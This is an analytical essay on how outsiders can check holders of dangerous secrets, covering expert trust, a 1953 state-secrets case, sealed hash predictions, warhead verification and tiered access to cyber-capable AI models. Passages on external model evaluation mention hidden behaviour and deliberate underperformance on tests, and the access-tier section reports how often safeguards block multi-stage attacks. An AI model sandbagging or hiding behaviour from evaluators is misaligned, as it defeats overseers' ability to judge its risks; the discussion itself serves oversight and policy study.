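Suppose a laboratory says it has found a way to make a virus spread faster and is keeping the method secret. Outsiders would normally ask to see the experiment, but showing it would reveal the method. A laboratory that had found nothing could give the same reason for refusing. The laboratory's judgement and restraint are hard to check for the same reason. An outsider would want to read its risk estimates, security plans and records of past decisions, but many of those would help a thief or a rival.

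### Trusting people whose reasons nobody can see

People often rely on experts whose evidence they have never seen. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that this can be rational. A person can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, as long as an expert has that evidence and the person has good reason to think the expert has done the necessary work. Hardwig adds that people who insisted on judging everything for themselves would hold cruder and less reliable beliefs. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes Hardwig's view that the person relying on the expert has no evidence for the claim itself. Even so, that person's belief is well founded only if somebody has examined the evidence properly.

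Most people couldn't follow the evidence even if it were public, but secrecy still affects them. A layperson who trusts a published result in physics is relying partly on the many other physicists who could have found a mistake in it. If the result is secret, those physicists can't check it.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence (including formal qualifications), signs of interest or bias, and track records. Secrecy damages some of these kinds of evidence much more than others.

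Secrecy most weakens outsiders' ability to judge a holder by its arguments. Goldman accepts that a novice can rarely judge an expert's technical claims, but thinks the novice may notice when one expert in a debate answers every objection and the other does not. A holder often can't answer an objection without revealing the secret, so it may lose such a debate even when it is right.

Agreement from other experts counts only if they are at least partly independent of one another. Let H be the claim that an idea is dangerous, and suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe it. After allowing for X's opinion, Y's agreement multiplies the odds on H by

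P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y always follows X, Y is as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. If each of five experts is four times as likely to call an idea dangerous when it is as when it isn't, five independent opinions that it is dangerous would multiply the odds by 1,024. One such opinion and four followers would multiply them by only 4. Members of a secret project are likely to be closer to the second case, because they read the same documents and the same leaders may have chosen them all. Goldman gives extra weight to someone who hears a colleague's reasons and tries hard to refute them before agreeing, but an outsider would have to know that the person had tried.

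Qualifications are easy to publish, but they show general competence rather than whether someone is right about a particular secret. Outsiders can also check for conflicts of interest, because they can often find out who funds a holder and who would profit from its decisions. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If the drugs were equally good and the nonprofit studies were always right, about 35% of the company-sponsored studies that did not reach unfavourable conclusions should have done so. The real share may be lower, since companies may sponsor studies of their most promising drugs.

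Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right probably knows something others don't. A holder can build the same kind of record if its secret predictions eventually become public. As with calibration scores, though, testing probabilities near 1% takes hundreds of outcomes.

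### Tenure without deference

Some people who worry about AI risk have suggested a compromise for researchers whose ideas may be too dangerous to publish. The researchers would first show their ability in public work. Funders would then give them a kind of tenure, so they could continue in private without having to show results. Nobody else would have to accept conclusions or follow instructions that depended on work the researchers had not shared.

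Giving a researcher tenure requires less evidence than obeying that researcher's secret warnings. A funder who is wrong about the researcher wastes some salaries, but a government that wrongly accepts a secret warning might ban a useful vaccine. The trusted-holder argument requires something closer to obedience, because outsiders have to live with the holder's decision about what to release.

Critics reply that a holder's good reputation doesn't show that its secret reasons are sound. Many AI researchers claim to have important unpublished insights, and most of them can't be right, so an outsider with no further evidence should think it very unlikely that any particular one is. Some critics go further and say that people who say they are withholding information for the public good, and cite their reputation as a reason to be believed, have given no evidence of their motives. Defenders answer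 that they can't explain why an idea is dangerous without spreading it.

The critics are right that reputation is weak evidence, but it isn't worthless. Past public work can show that a researcher is good at a closely related problem, though it reveals less about their motives. A researcher could also demonstrate what the secret makes possible, or share the secret with a third party who agrees to keep it. A demonstration can be very convincing. The bombings of August 1945 left no doubt that the United States had an atomic bomb, but they also showed every other country that a bomb would work.

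Secrecy can also damage reasoning inside a group. Some members of the effective altruism movement who work on preventing pandemics complain that junior people defer to senior ones without knowing their reasons. Senior people disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, and they can't easily explain where a newcomer has gone wrong. The critics say newcomers keep returning to a few approved projects, such as protective equipment and disinfecting air with ultraviolet light, and neglect other defences that might work just as well.

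Secrecy also makes it harder to persuade outsiders. High-quality powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion and last about five years. A government would want to know what threat could justify spending $8 billion a year, and the people asking for the money may be unwilling to describe it. One grantmaker in the field replied that much of the field's secrecy exists because writing things up takes time and funders worry about their public image and relations with donors, not because the information is dangerous. If so, the field could become considerably more open without releasing anything hazardous.

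### What the Air Force would not show a judge

Secrecy can also hide a holder's mistakes. On 6 October 1948, an American B-29 bomber crashed near Waycross, Georgia, during a flight to test secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 people on board died. The widows of three civilian observers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force said it could not hand over the report without "seriously hampering national security". The trial judge ordered the government to show him the report so he could decide whether it contained secrets. The government refused, so he treated the government's negligence as established and awarded damages.

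The Supreme Court overturned the award by six votes to three. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), Chief Justice Vinson wrote that judges must decide whether a claim of secrecy is justified without forcing the government to reveal the secret. If the circumstances show a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, he wrote, a court should not insist on an examination of the evidence, "even by the judge alone, in chambers". Vinson also thought the widows had another way to prove their case, because the Air Force had offered to let them question the three surviving crew members. The widows later settled for a total of $170,000, according to the American Bar Association's *ABA Journal*.

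The Air Force declassified the report in 1996, and it appeared online in 2000. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, it mentioned the secret equipment without giving details and otherwise described the negligence that had caused the accident. The families said that the report blamed the base commander, the mechanics and the crew. Fisher (2007), in *The State Secrets Privilege*, adds that when the widows' lawyers asked whether the government had prescribed engine changes to prevent overheating, the government answered no, which the report showed was false. Fisher also notes that newspapers had reported the secret equipment the day after the crash.

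The families went back to court, claiming that the Air Force had lied. According to the Reporters Committee, the government replied that papers which look trivial today may have been sensitive fifty years earlier. The families lost because the courts did not find that the government had committed fraud. Even if the Air Force did not deliberately lie, the Supreme Court's ruling was a bad way to check a holder, because the Court accepted the claim of secrecy when no judge had read the report.

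Courts had a better method, which was for the judge to read the disputed document privately. Fisher describes a 1949 case about a Navy plane crash, *Cresmer v. United States*, in which the judge read the investigators' report, found no military secrets in it and let the plaintiff see it. The judge's review added only one reader, so the risk of a leak was small. A holder can arrange similar checks by giving an outside inspector security clearance. The inspector can check whether the documents support the holder's claims, but might see only the documents the holder provides.

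The trial judge in the Waycross case had also penalised the government for withholding the accident report. Suppose that a fifth of accident reports reveal negligence and that the government withholds all of these, along with half of the others because they contain real secrets. A third of the withheld reports then reveal negligence. A court that never penalises withholding protects the government in all these cases. If withholding a report means losing the lawsuit, the government has a reason to show the judge any report that would help its defence, and it can still keep a real secret by paying damages.

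### Sealed predictions

A holder can record what it believes now, keep the record secret, and later prove what it recorded. In 1676 the English scientist Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a string of jumbled letters, and he revealed the sentence two years later. Today a holder can use a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The holder writes down a prediction, adds a long random number, and publishes only the hash of the two together. The random number prevents a rival from identifying the prediction by hashing likely guesses and looking for a match. When the secret is no longer dangerous, the holder publishes the prediction and the random number, and anyone can recalculate the hash to check that it matches.

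Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under a modern standard such as SHA-256. A match therefore proves that the prediction existed when the hash appeared and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the holder had good reasons for the prediction, or that it made only one. With ten yes-or-no questions, a dishonest holder could seal all 1,024 possible sets of answers and later open only the set that turned out to be correct. To prevent this, the holder has to announce how many predictions it is making, and outsiders should count any that it never opens as wrong.

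Some hazards will never be safe to reveal, but a holder can seal other things and reveal them later, such as when it expects rivals to catch up or what test result would make it stop. Anthropic could have sealed the planned start date for pretraining its next model and revealed it when it announced the delay in November 2026. This would have been good evidence that the delay was real, unless the company had sealed a false date so that it could later claim a delay.

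### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Arms control has a similar problem. A country that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads may have to prove that they are real, but an inspector who examined them closely would learn how they work. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a solution in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that an object is identical to a reference warhead, which the inspector might pick at random from a deployed missile.

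The inspectors fire neutrons through each object at a bank of detectors. The number of neutrons that reach a detector depends on the material in the way, so the raw counts would reveal the design. The country under inspection hides them by secretly giving each detector a starting count, equal to a fixed total minus the count it expects from a real warhead. If the total is 1,000 and the country expects 400 neutrons at one detector, that detector starts at about 600. With a real warhead, every detector finishes close to 1,000, and the inspectors see a flat image that contains no information about the design. The starting counts also vary randomly, so the small differences between detectors reveal nothing.

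A country with a fake warhead could try to set the detectors' starting counts to suit the fake. The inspector guards against this by choosing which of two prepared banks of detectors to use for the reference warhead and which to use for the object being checked. If the country has prepared one bank for the real warhead and one for the fake, there is a 50% chance that the inspector will swap them and expose the fake. Over ten rounds with new detectors, the country's chance of escaping detection every time is 1 in 1,024.

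In 2016, Glaser, Goldston and colleagues tested the method in a laboratory on blocks of metal, and it could tell different arrangements of the blocks apart. As far as is publicly known, no treaty inspection has used it on a warhead. The method would prove only that two objects match. The inspector would still have to know that the reference warhead is genuine, and the country could have more warheads hidden elsewhere.

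### Testing an AI model from outside

An AI company can let outside evaluators test a model without giving them a copy. How much they can find out depends on the access the company allows, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They define three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

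| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | What they can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask it questions, read its reasoning and switch off its safety filters | Basic facts about its training, internal tests and safeguards | Obvious dangers |
| AL2 | Retrain it on their own data and see how likely it was to choose each word | How the company ran its own tests | Abilities that ordinary questions miss, and weak safeguards |
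| AL3 | Inspect and change its internal workings | Full internal test reports, details of the training data and rules for staff access | Hidden behaviour, deliberate underperformance in tests and errors in the company's results |

At the first level, evaluators can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in response to one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. Evaluators would need about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Skilled evaluators do better because they choose prompts deliberately, but they need time to work out where to look. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

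As of January 2026, companies had given evaluators parts of AL2, and Charnock and colleagues thought all of AL2 was feasible. No outside evaluator had yet tried evaluating a closed model with full access to its internal workings. Evaluators with deeper access might learn a model's design or find ways around its safeguards that would help an attacker if they leaked. An evaluator who works for several companies might also carry know-how from one to another. Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own computers and recording what evaluators do. Cryptographic methods, including zero-knowledge proofs, could let outsiders check facts about a model or its training data without seeing either. Charnock and colleagues think these methods will probably have to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large models.

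With most of this access, outsiders learn about the model rather than the company. An evaluator can learn that a model is good at hacking, but not whether the company's managers would delay a profitable release because of it. The main exceptions are at AL3, where evaluators can compare the company's internal test results with its public statements and read its rules about which employees can use the model. At lower levels, they may have to accept the company's word. METR once asked OpenAI whether METR's findings contradicted the company's internal results, and OpenAI only assured it that they did not.

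### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in went further than a test before release. METR studied how OpenAI's agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, and it published its findings in August 2026, on the same day as OpenAI's report. So an outside group can examine a restricted system and publish embarrassing facts about it without releasing the system. But OpenAI could hardly have kept this incident quiet, because Hugging Face had already disclosed it. Outsiders can't learn from the investigation how many other incidents went unnoticed by their victims.

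Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company continuously, might be able to check a holder that must keep secrets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies host such evaluators from outside organisations. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did, and the news agency ANI reported that month that Altman had promised OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator who visits before a release sees the model the company has chosen to hand over. One who stays could also see models the company never releases and hear staff object to decisions the public doesn't know about.

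If a company can remove an embedded evaluator at will or block a critical report, outsiders can learn little from that evaluator's silence. Evaluators who spend years among the company's staff may also come to share their views, which would make them more like Goldman's followers than independent experts. Replacing evaluators regularly could help, but it would give more people access to the company's secrets.

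On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press and Forbes reported that month. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. A company could abandon it if it became inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

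Illinois will make audits compulsory from 2028. This makes audits more certain to happen than the Accord does, because a company can't simply withdraw from a legal duty. But the requirement won't help outsiders before then, and even afterwards an auditor may check only whether a company has followed its own safety rules, not whether those rules are good enough.

By the end of 2026, outsiders had tested models before release, investigated one serious incident, and reviewed some of OpenAI's safeguards during its September pause. They had not verified the repairs that followed.

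### Who picks and pays the checker

In many industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

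The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the money. An AI evaluation is also harder to check than a measurement of chimney smoke, because two teams may disagree about how to measure the danger. Still, an AI company could pay into a fund that a regulator uses to hire evaluators, and a second team could repeat a random sample of their tests. There may not be enough qualified evaluators to assign them at random, and each team would need access to the secret.

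Someone also has to check the evaluators. Hardwig points out that a person who asks one expert about another is still relying on experts. This chain of reliance ends if outsiders can do the check themselves, for example by recalculating a hash. It can also end with a checker whose interests oppose the holder's. Americans can trust an American inspector who confirms that a Russian warhead is real, because the inspector has no reason to help Russia cheat. An AI company's competitors have the skill and the motive to find its faults, but the company can't let them inspect its work without revealing commercial secrets.

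To judge an AI company, the public therefore has to rely on evaluators it can't fully check. Using several helps only if they are independent. If three independent teams each have a 70% chance of finding a serious fault, there is a 97% chance that at least one will find it. But if all three can read only documents the company selected, and those documents don't reveal the fault, their combined chance is close to zero.

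## How a holder decides who else may use what it holds

In 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity tried to restrict the details of two bird flu experiments to people who needed them. Two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had each made a version of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus, H5N1, seldom passes from one person to another, but more than half of the people with confirmed infections had died. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. That December the board advised both journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let somebody repeat the work. Only people with a legitimate need, such as those developing vaccines or watching for new strains, would receive those details.

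### Why the flu plan failed

The board could only advise, so the plan depended on the journals. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said the journal's response would depend heavily on a written government plan for getting the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. The government never produced a workable plan. Someone would have had to store the details, decide who needed them and stop recipients from passing them on. Many of those with the best claim to the details worked in countries where H5N1 was infecting poultry and people, and an American office would have struggled to vet them all. Those countries also supplied virus samples to foreign laboratories and expected to share in what those laboratories learned.

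US export rules were another obstacle. They largely exempt research that scientists publish openly, but the exemption might not have covered deliberately withheld details, so sending these abroad could have required a licence. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people, mostly flu researchers and health officials, to Geneva. They concluded that a system for sharing the details would take too long to set up, and they favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

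The board reversed its advice on 30 March, after reading revised versions of the papers and hearing a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and could help health agencies recognise dangerous strains. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained afterwards that the organisers had planned the meeting to produce that result. Both papers had appeared in full by late June.

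The reversal is weak evidence that the details were harmless. Without a way to share them selectively, the board had to choose between releasing them to everyone and releasing them to no one, and a member who wanted neither had to pick the less bad option. A selective system might not have kept the details secret for long. The World Health Organization's flu network included more than 130 national laboratories. If each had a 1% chance of leaking the details in a year, there would have been an even chance of an irreversible leak within about six months.

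### Lending the tool without the knowledge

Unlike the flu board, an AI developer can let people use what it holds without giving them a copy. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that a trained AI model is both information that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use. He compares access to the tool with a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. In an early example, OpenAI let approved users send requests to GPT-3 over the internet while the model stayed on the company's servers.

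Shevlane argues that withholding part of a technology's design rarely blocks bad uses while allowing good ones. It usually either prevents people from using the technology at all or leaves them able to use it however they like. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. The flu board's plan had a similar flaw, because the details that would help a laboratory recognise a dangerous strain could also help somebody make one.

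Shevlane adds that a developer's power to vet users, block requests and withdraw access is worth little if users can get around it by copying or retraining the model. The developer therefore has to protect the model from theft and supervise any retraining it allows.

Lending a tool changes how much a holder needs to trust each user. Suppose an honest user does good worth B, a dishonest one could do harm worth H, and the chance that an applicant is dishonest is m. Let k be the share of the harm that still happens despite blocks, monitoring and closed accounts. Admitting the applicant is worthwhile if (1 − m)B is greater than mkH, which means that

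m < B / (B + kH)

If the possible harm is 1,000 times the good and the holder cannot prevent any of it (k = 1), it should admit only applicants with less than a 0.1% chance of being dishonest. If its controls prevent 90% of the harm, the limit rises to about 1%. In the earlier example of an access programme that attracts the wrong people, an applicant who had passed a polygraph still had a 0.24% chance of being one of them. A holder should refuse to tell that applicant a secret but could reasonably lend them a well-guarded tool.

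Structured access has less of an advantage when the tool's answers are themselves dangerous, and it protects least when a single answer is enough to do the harm. A company can stop a hacker's next attack by closing the account, but it can't take back a dangerous protocol that a biologist has already read. Structured access therefore protects better against hacking than against the misuse of biology.

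### Proposals for finer control

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research organisation, proposes giving defenders better access to AI hacking abilities than attackers get. The report calls this differential access and describes three versions. For abilities with little potential for harm, developers would promote wide use, including by defenders who lack money or staff. They would give different users different levels of access to riskier abilities. They would deny access to the most dangerous ones by default, with exceptions for a few trusted defenders.

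Any such scheme must link each user's permissions to the model's outputs. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may use identical words to ask how a virus infects cells. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) suggests sorting outputs into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and releasing each output only to users whose verified credentials match its category. A virologist's credentials would not unlock help with hacking. The proposal is conceptual and does not show how often a working system would misclassify outputs.

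Developers could also try to build the dangerous ability as a separate part of the model. Normally, each piece of training data can adjust parameters throughout a model. Gradient routing, a technique Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, confines the adjustments from chosen data to a chosen part, which developers can later remove. A company could then run the complete model for vetted users and the reduced one for everyone else. Users of the reduced model could not restore the missing ability with clever prompts, which can sometimes get past a complete model's safety filters.

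Separating hacking ability from a model's other skills would be difficult because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning. Removing everything that helps the model find flaws would probably also make it worse at writing safe code. Rare technical knowledge, such as how to grow a particular pathogen, may be easier to separate.

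### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic used a simpler control for Mythos Preview and picked the users itself. It gave access to 11 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It paid for up to $100 million of their use. Anthropic wanted them to repair their software before attackers had a model as good. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

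On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) mentions a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

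Anthropic chose partners mainly by B in the formula, the good that each could do with the model. That makes sense if Anthropic can serve only a few organisations, since repairing an operating system protects everyone who runs it. But an organisation that could do a lot of good is not necessarily less likely to employ someone dishonest. A larger organisation may also have more people who could misuse the model, unless the organisation limits who has access.

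Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these are rated high or critical in severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the data come from a survey of only some partners.

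That estimate is plausible but optimistic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) says the survey data came from 33 reports. If each report covers one partner, those partners found about 3,900 flaws each on average, and 200 partners at that rate would have found about six times the reported total. But partners with the most to report were probably more likely to answer, and organisations with less software would have fewer flaws to find.

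Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, developers had released about 9,300 patches by October, about 7% of the number of flaws found. Bruce Schneier, who helped measure how often people rediscover software flaws, had already complained about the low rate of repair after Anthropic's first progress report. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he also rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic withheld the details and in effect told readers to trust it.

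Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unfixed flaws. It published a cryptographic hash for many of the flaws that Mythos found before the launch, and promised to reveal the text behind each hash after the flaw is repaired. The hashes will eventually show that Anthropic knew about those flaws in April, but not how many of the 129,000 are real or whether an older model would have found the same ones.

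Knowledge of the unrepaired flaws is also a new hazard, spread across about 200 organisations. If nobody repaired any of the 33,000 serious flaws, and outsiders rediscovered them at the 5.7% a year that Ablon measured, outsiders would find about 1,900 within a year. The number could be much higher once attackers have similar models. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other AI companies to develop such models within 6 to 12 months.

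### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic also said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It could not choose that many by hand. If 200,000 of them had access and each had the assumed 1% chance of a leak in a year, leaks would average more than five a day. Whoever runs a programme of that size has to assume that some bad users will get in, and has to limit what they can do.

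In August Anthropic let customers of its Claude Security service have Mythos 5 scan their code and list flaws with suggested repairs, but they could not ask Mythos for anything else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer, because the riskiest behaviour happens when a user can steer the model directly. It is safer, but an attacker could still scan somebody else's program and use the list of flaws. Anthropic says the service is for code that customers own, but this rule is hard to enforce for open-source software, which anybody can copy.

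On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had let vetted security teams use its other models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cybersecurity work. The merged programme relaxes these blocks in three tiers.

Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious programs and confirming that a suspected flaw is real, and both individuals and organisations can apply. Red Team Access is only for organisations and adds simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for organisations that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Anthropic and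 the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access, but existing Glasswing partners moved into the tier without a new review for the models they already used.

Anthropic tested the tiers on ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a cyberattack in several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each challenge five times with each tier's safeguards.

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
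|---|---|---|
| Public | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

ETV Bharat reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, about the same as the 68% under Red Team Access. The Red Team safeguards therefore gave no protection on these challenges. They still block some actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise Anthropic depends on having admitted the right people and on noticing when one of them misuses the model.

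Defense Access is much less dangerous in the wrong hands. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, an attacker would expect 11 or 12 blocked attempts before the first success, and each block would give Anthropic a chance to notice. But the four successes may all have come from one or two easy challenges, which an attacker could complete without being blocked many times. The test also doesn't show how often Mythos would succeed, because Anthropic ran it on Opus 5.5.

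The higher tiers also limit each organisation to 75 users with Red Team Access or 25 with Specialized Access. If 200 Glasswing partners each filled 25 places, 5,000 people would have access with the fewest blocks. The chance that at least one of them would betray the trust placed in them within a year would be about 2% at Grimes's leak rate and about 78% at the rate of spying in wartime Los Alamos. The limit is much safer than opening the model to every employee, but even 5,000 carefully chosen people may be too many to trust without monitoring.

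Anthropic normally requires users to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. It makes an exception for organisations that already have permission to use certain models without Anthropic keeping any data. The exception may be reasonable for a bank or a government agency with secrets of its own, but it means Anthropic knows less about how those users behave, and monitoring is one of the few protections left in the Red Team tier.

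### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber works similarly. The Decoder describes three tiers: the public model, a version of GPT-5.5 with looser filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has the fewest restrictions. At first, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request for a demonstration attack on a known flaw in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. The model with trusted access writes the demonstration, while the public model refuses or offers something safer, such as a program that checks whether a site has the flaw.

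OpenAI also tries to prevent thieves from taking over a trusted person's account. SecurityBrief UK reports that individuals who use its most permissive models must turn on extra account security, while organisations can instead declare that their staff sign in with a phishing-resistant method. Vetting can't prevent account theft, because an honest user can still have a password stolen. In April, people gained unauthorised access to Mythos partly by using a contractor's legitimate credentials.

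OpenAI announced a special access programme for life-science research in its August 2025 account of GPT-5's safety. Customers could get detailed answers to questions that the public model refuses if OpenAI was satisfied with their purpose, oversight, and biosafety and security controls. OpenAI would still block requests related to weapons.

### What the schemes check

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the most detailed rules. To prove their identity, individuals show a government-issued photo ID and organisations give their registration number. A testing firm can support its Red Team application with a professional accreditation or public credit for a flaw it found. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

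| Scheme | Identity | Employer | Purpose | Security controls | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, June 2026 | Organisation chosen by Anthropic | Maintains critical code | Finding and fixing flaws | Anthropic's requirements | Not stated |
| Defense Access | Photo document or business registration | Only if an organisation applies | Description of security work | Multi-factor sign-in, short-lived keys | Kept, with exemptions |
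| Red Team Access | Business registration | Proof of a genuine testing team or firm | Authorised tests | As above, plus company devices, network limits and staff background checks | Kept, with exemptions |
| Specialized Access | As Red Team, with US government review | Authorised to test critical systems | Work that Red Team Access blocks | As Red Team, plus managed devices with malware protection | Kept, with exemptions |
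| OpenAI, cyber | Verified user | Critical infrastructure, for GPT-5.5-Cyber at launch | Approved security work | Extra account security or phishing-resistant sign-in | Monitored |
| OpenAI, biology | Vetted customer | Vetted customer | Beneficial research or biodefence | Biosafety and security controls | Monitored for weapons-related use |

The holder checks some of these better than others. Anthropic looks at an applicant's documents, but it asks organisations only to declare that they have the security controls, including background checks on staff. An organisation that wants access has a reason to overstate its controls. Inspecting a few users at random, and withdrawing access from any that made a false declaration, would make the declarations more reliable at little cost.

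Anthropic does not ask applicants to forecast anything or to show that they reason well about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's requirements likewise concern who the users are, what they are doing and how they protect their accounts. So the largest attempts to choose users for a restricted AI capability have not included the test that the strong form of the trusted-holder argument would require.

For most users, the companies are right to leave out opinions about human extinction. A hospital's security team needs to find flaws in the hospital's computers, and its opinion about extinction has little to do with whether it will do that work safely. Even if the opinion did matter, nobody has a good way to test it. A calibration test would turn away some good defenders and would not screen out a well-calibrated criminal.

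Judgement matters more for people testing critical systems, because an honest tester who underestimates the danger could cut off a city's electricity. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. It could also ask applicants for Specialized Access to explain how a test might go wrong, what would make them stop it and how they would restore the system. An experienced engineer can assess those answers before any test begins.

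Users who find serious flaws also become holders on a small scale, since they have to decide whom to tell and when. The programme does consider whether a person has a record of reporting flaws to the makers of the software. Someone with such a record was willing, at least in those cases, to get the flaws fixed rather than sell them to criminals. That is evidence of restraint as well as skill, in decisions very similar to the ones the person will face with Mythos.

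The strong form is more reasonable when the holder must share the knowledge itself. A scientist who received the missing flu details could have passed them to a colleague, who could have passed them on, and the board could not have stopped either of them. Each recipient would therefore have needed good judgement about the danger as well as honesty. The holder could ask that of Critch's three friends, but hardly of everyone working at 130 laboratories.

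### The people left out

In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the two companies as a new centre of power that helps decide which defenders get the best tools. Two of Glasswing's named partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. A smaller competitor without Mythos could lose customers to them even if its staff were just as skilled and honest. By October such a firm could at least apply for Red Team Access. For small firms with no accreditation, Anthropic accepts other evidence, including two certified testers and a recent client reference.

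Independent researchers have a stronger complaint. People outside the affected company find many serious flaws, yet an individual cannot get Red Team Access however good their record is. Individuals can use Defense Access to confirm flaws, but that version of the model completed only 4 of 50 attacks in Anthropic's own test. The reason for the restriction is that an organisation can supply background checks, company devices and a manager who answers for its staff, which one person working at home usually cannot. Still, a researcher with a long public record may be less likely to misuse the model than the newest of 75 users at a large company. Anthropic could admit a few such researchers through a university or non-profit that took responsibility for them.

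Open-source projects were at a disadvantage because volunteers with little time or money run many of them. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups when it launched Glasswing, and in August it added a fund of $35 million in credits for its models. In October it began offering projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. Anthropic (2026) announced the scans along with a programme for critical infrastructure, and admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Free scans are a good answer to the complaint about access, but they will also give volunteers more flaws to repair, so the projects may need paid programmers more than another way to find flaws.

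Review speed also matters to applicants. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews. If rivals will have similar models within 6 to 12 months, a two-month wait could use up a sixth to a third of the time a defender has to prepare. Anthropic reduces this loss by giving lower-tier access during the review to applicants who qualify for it.

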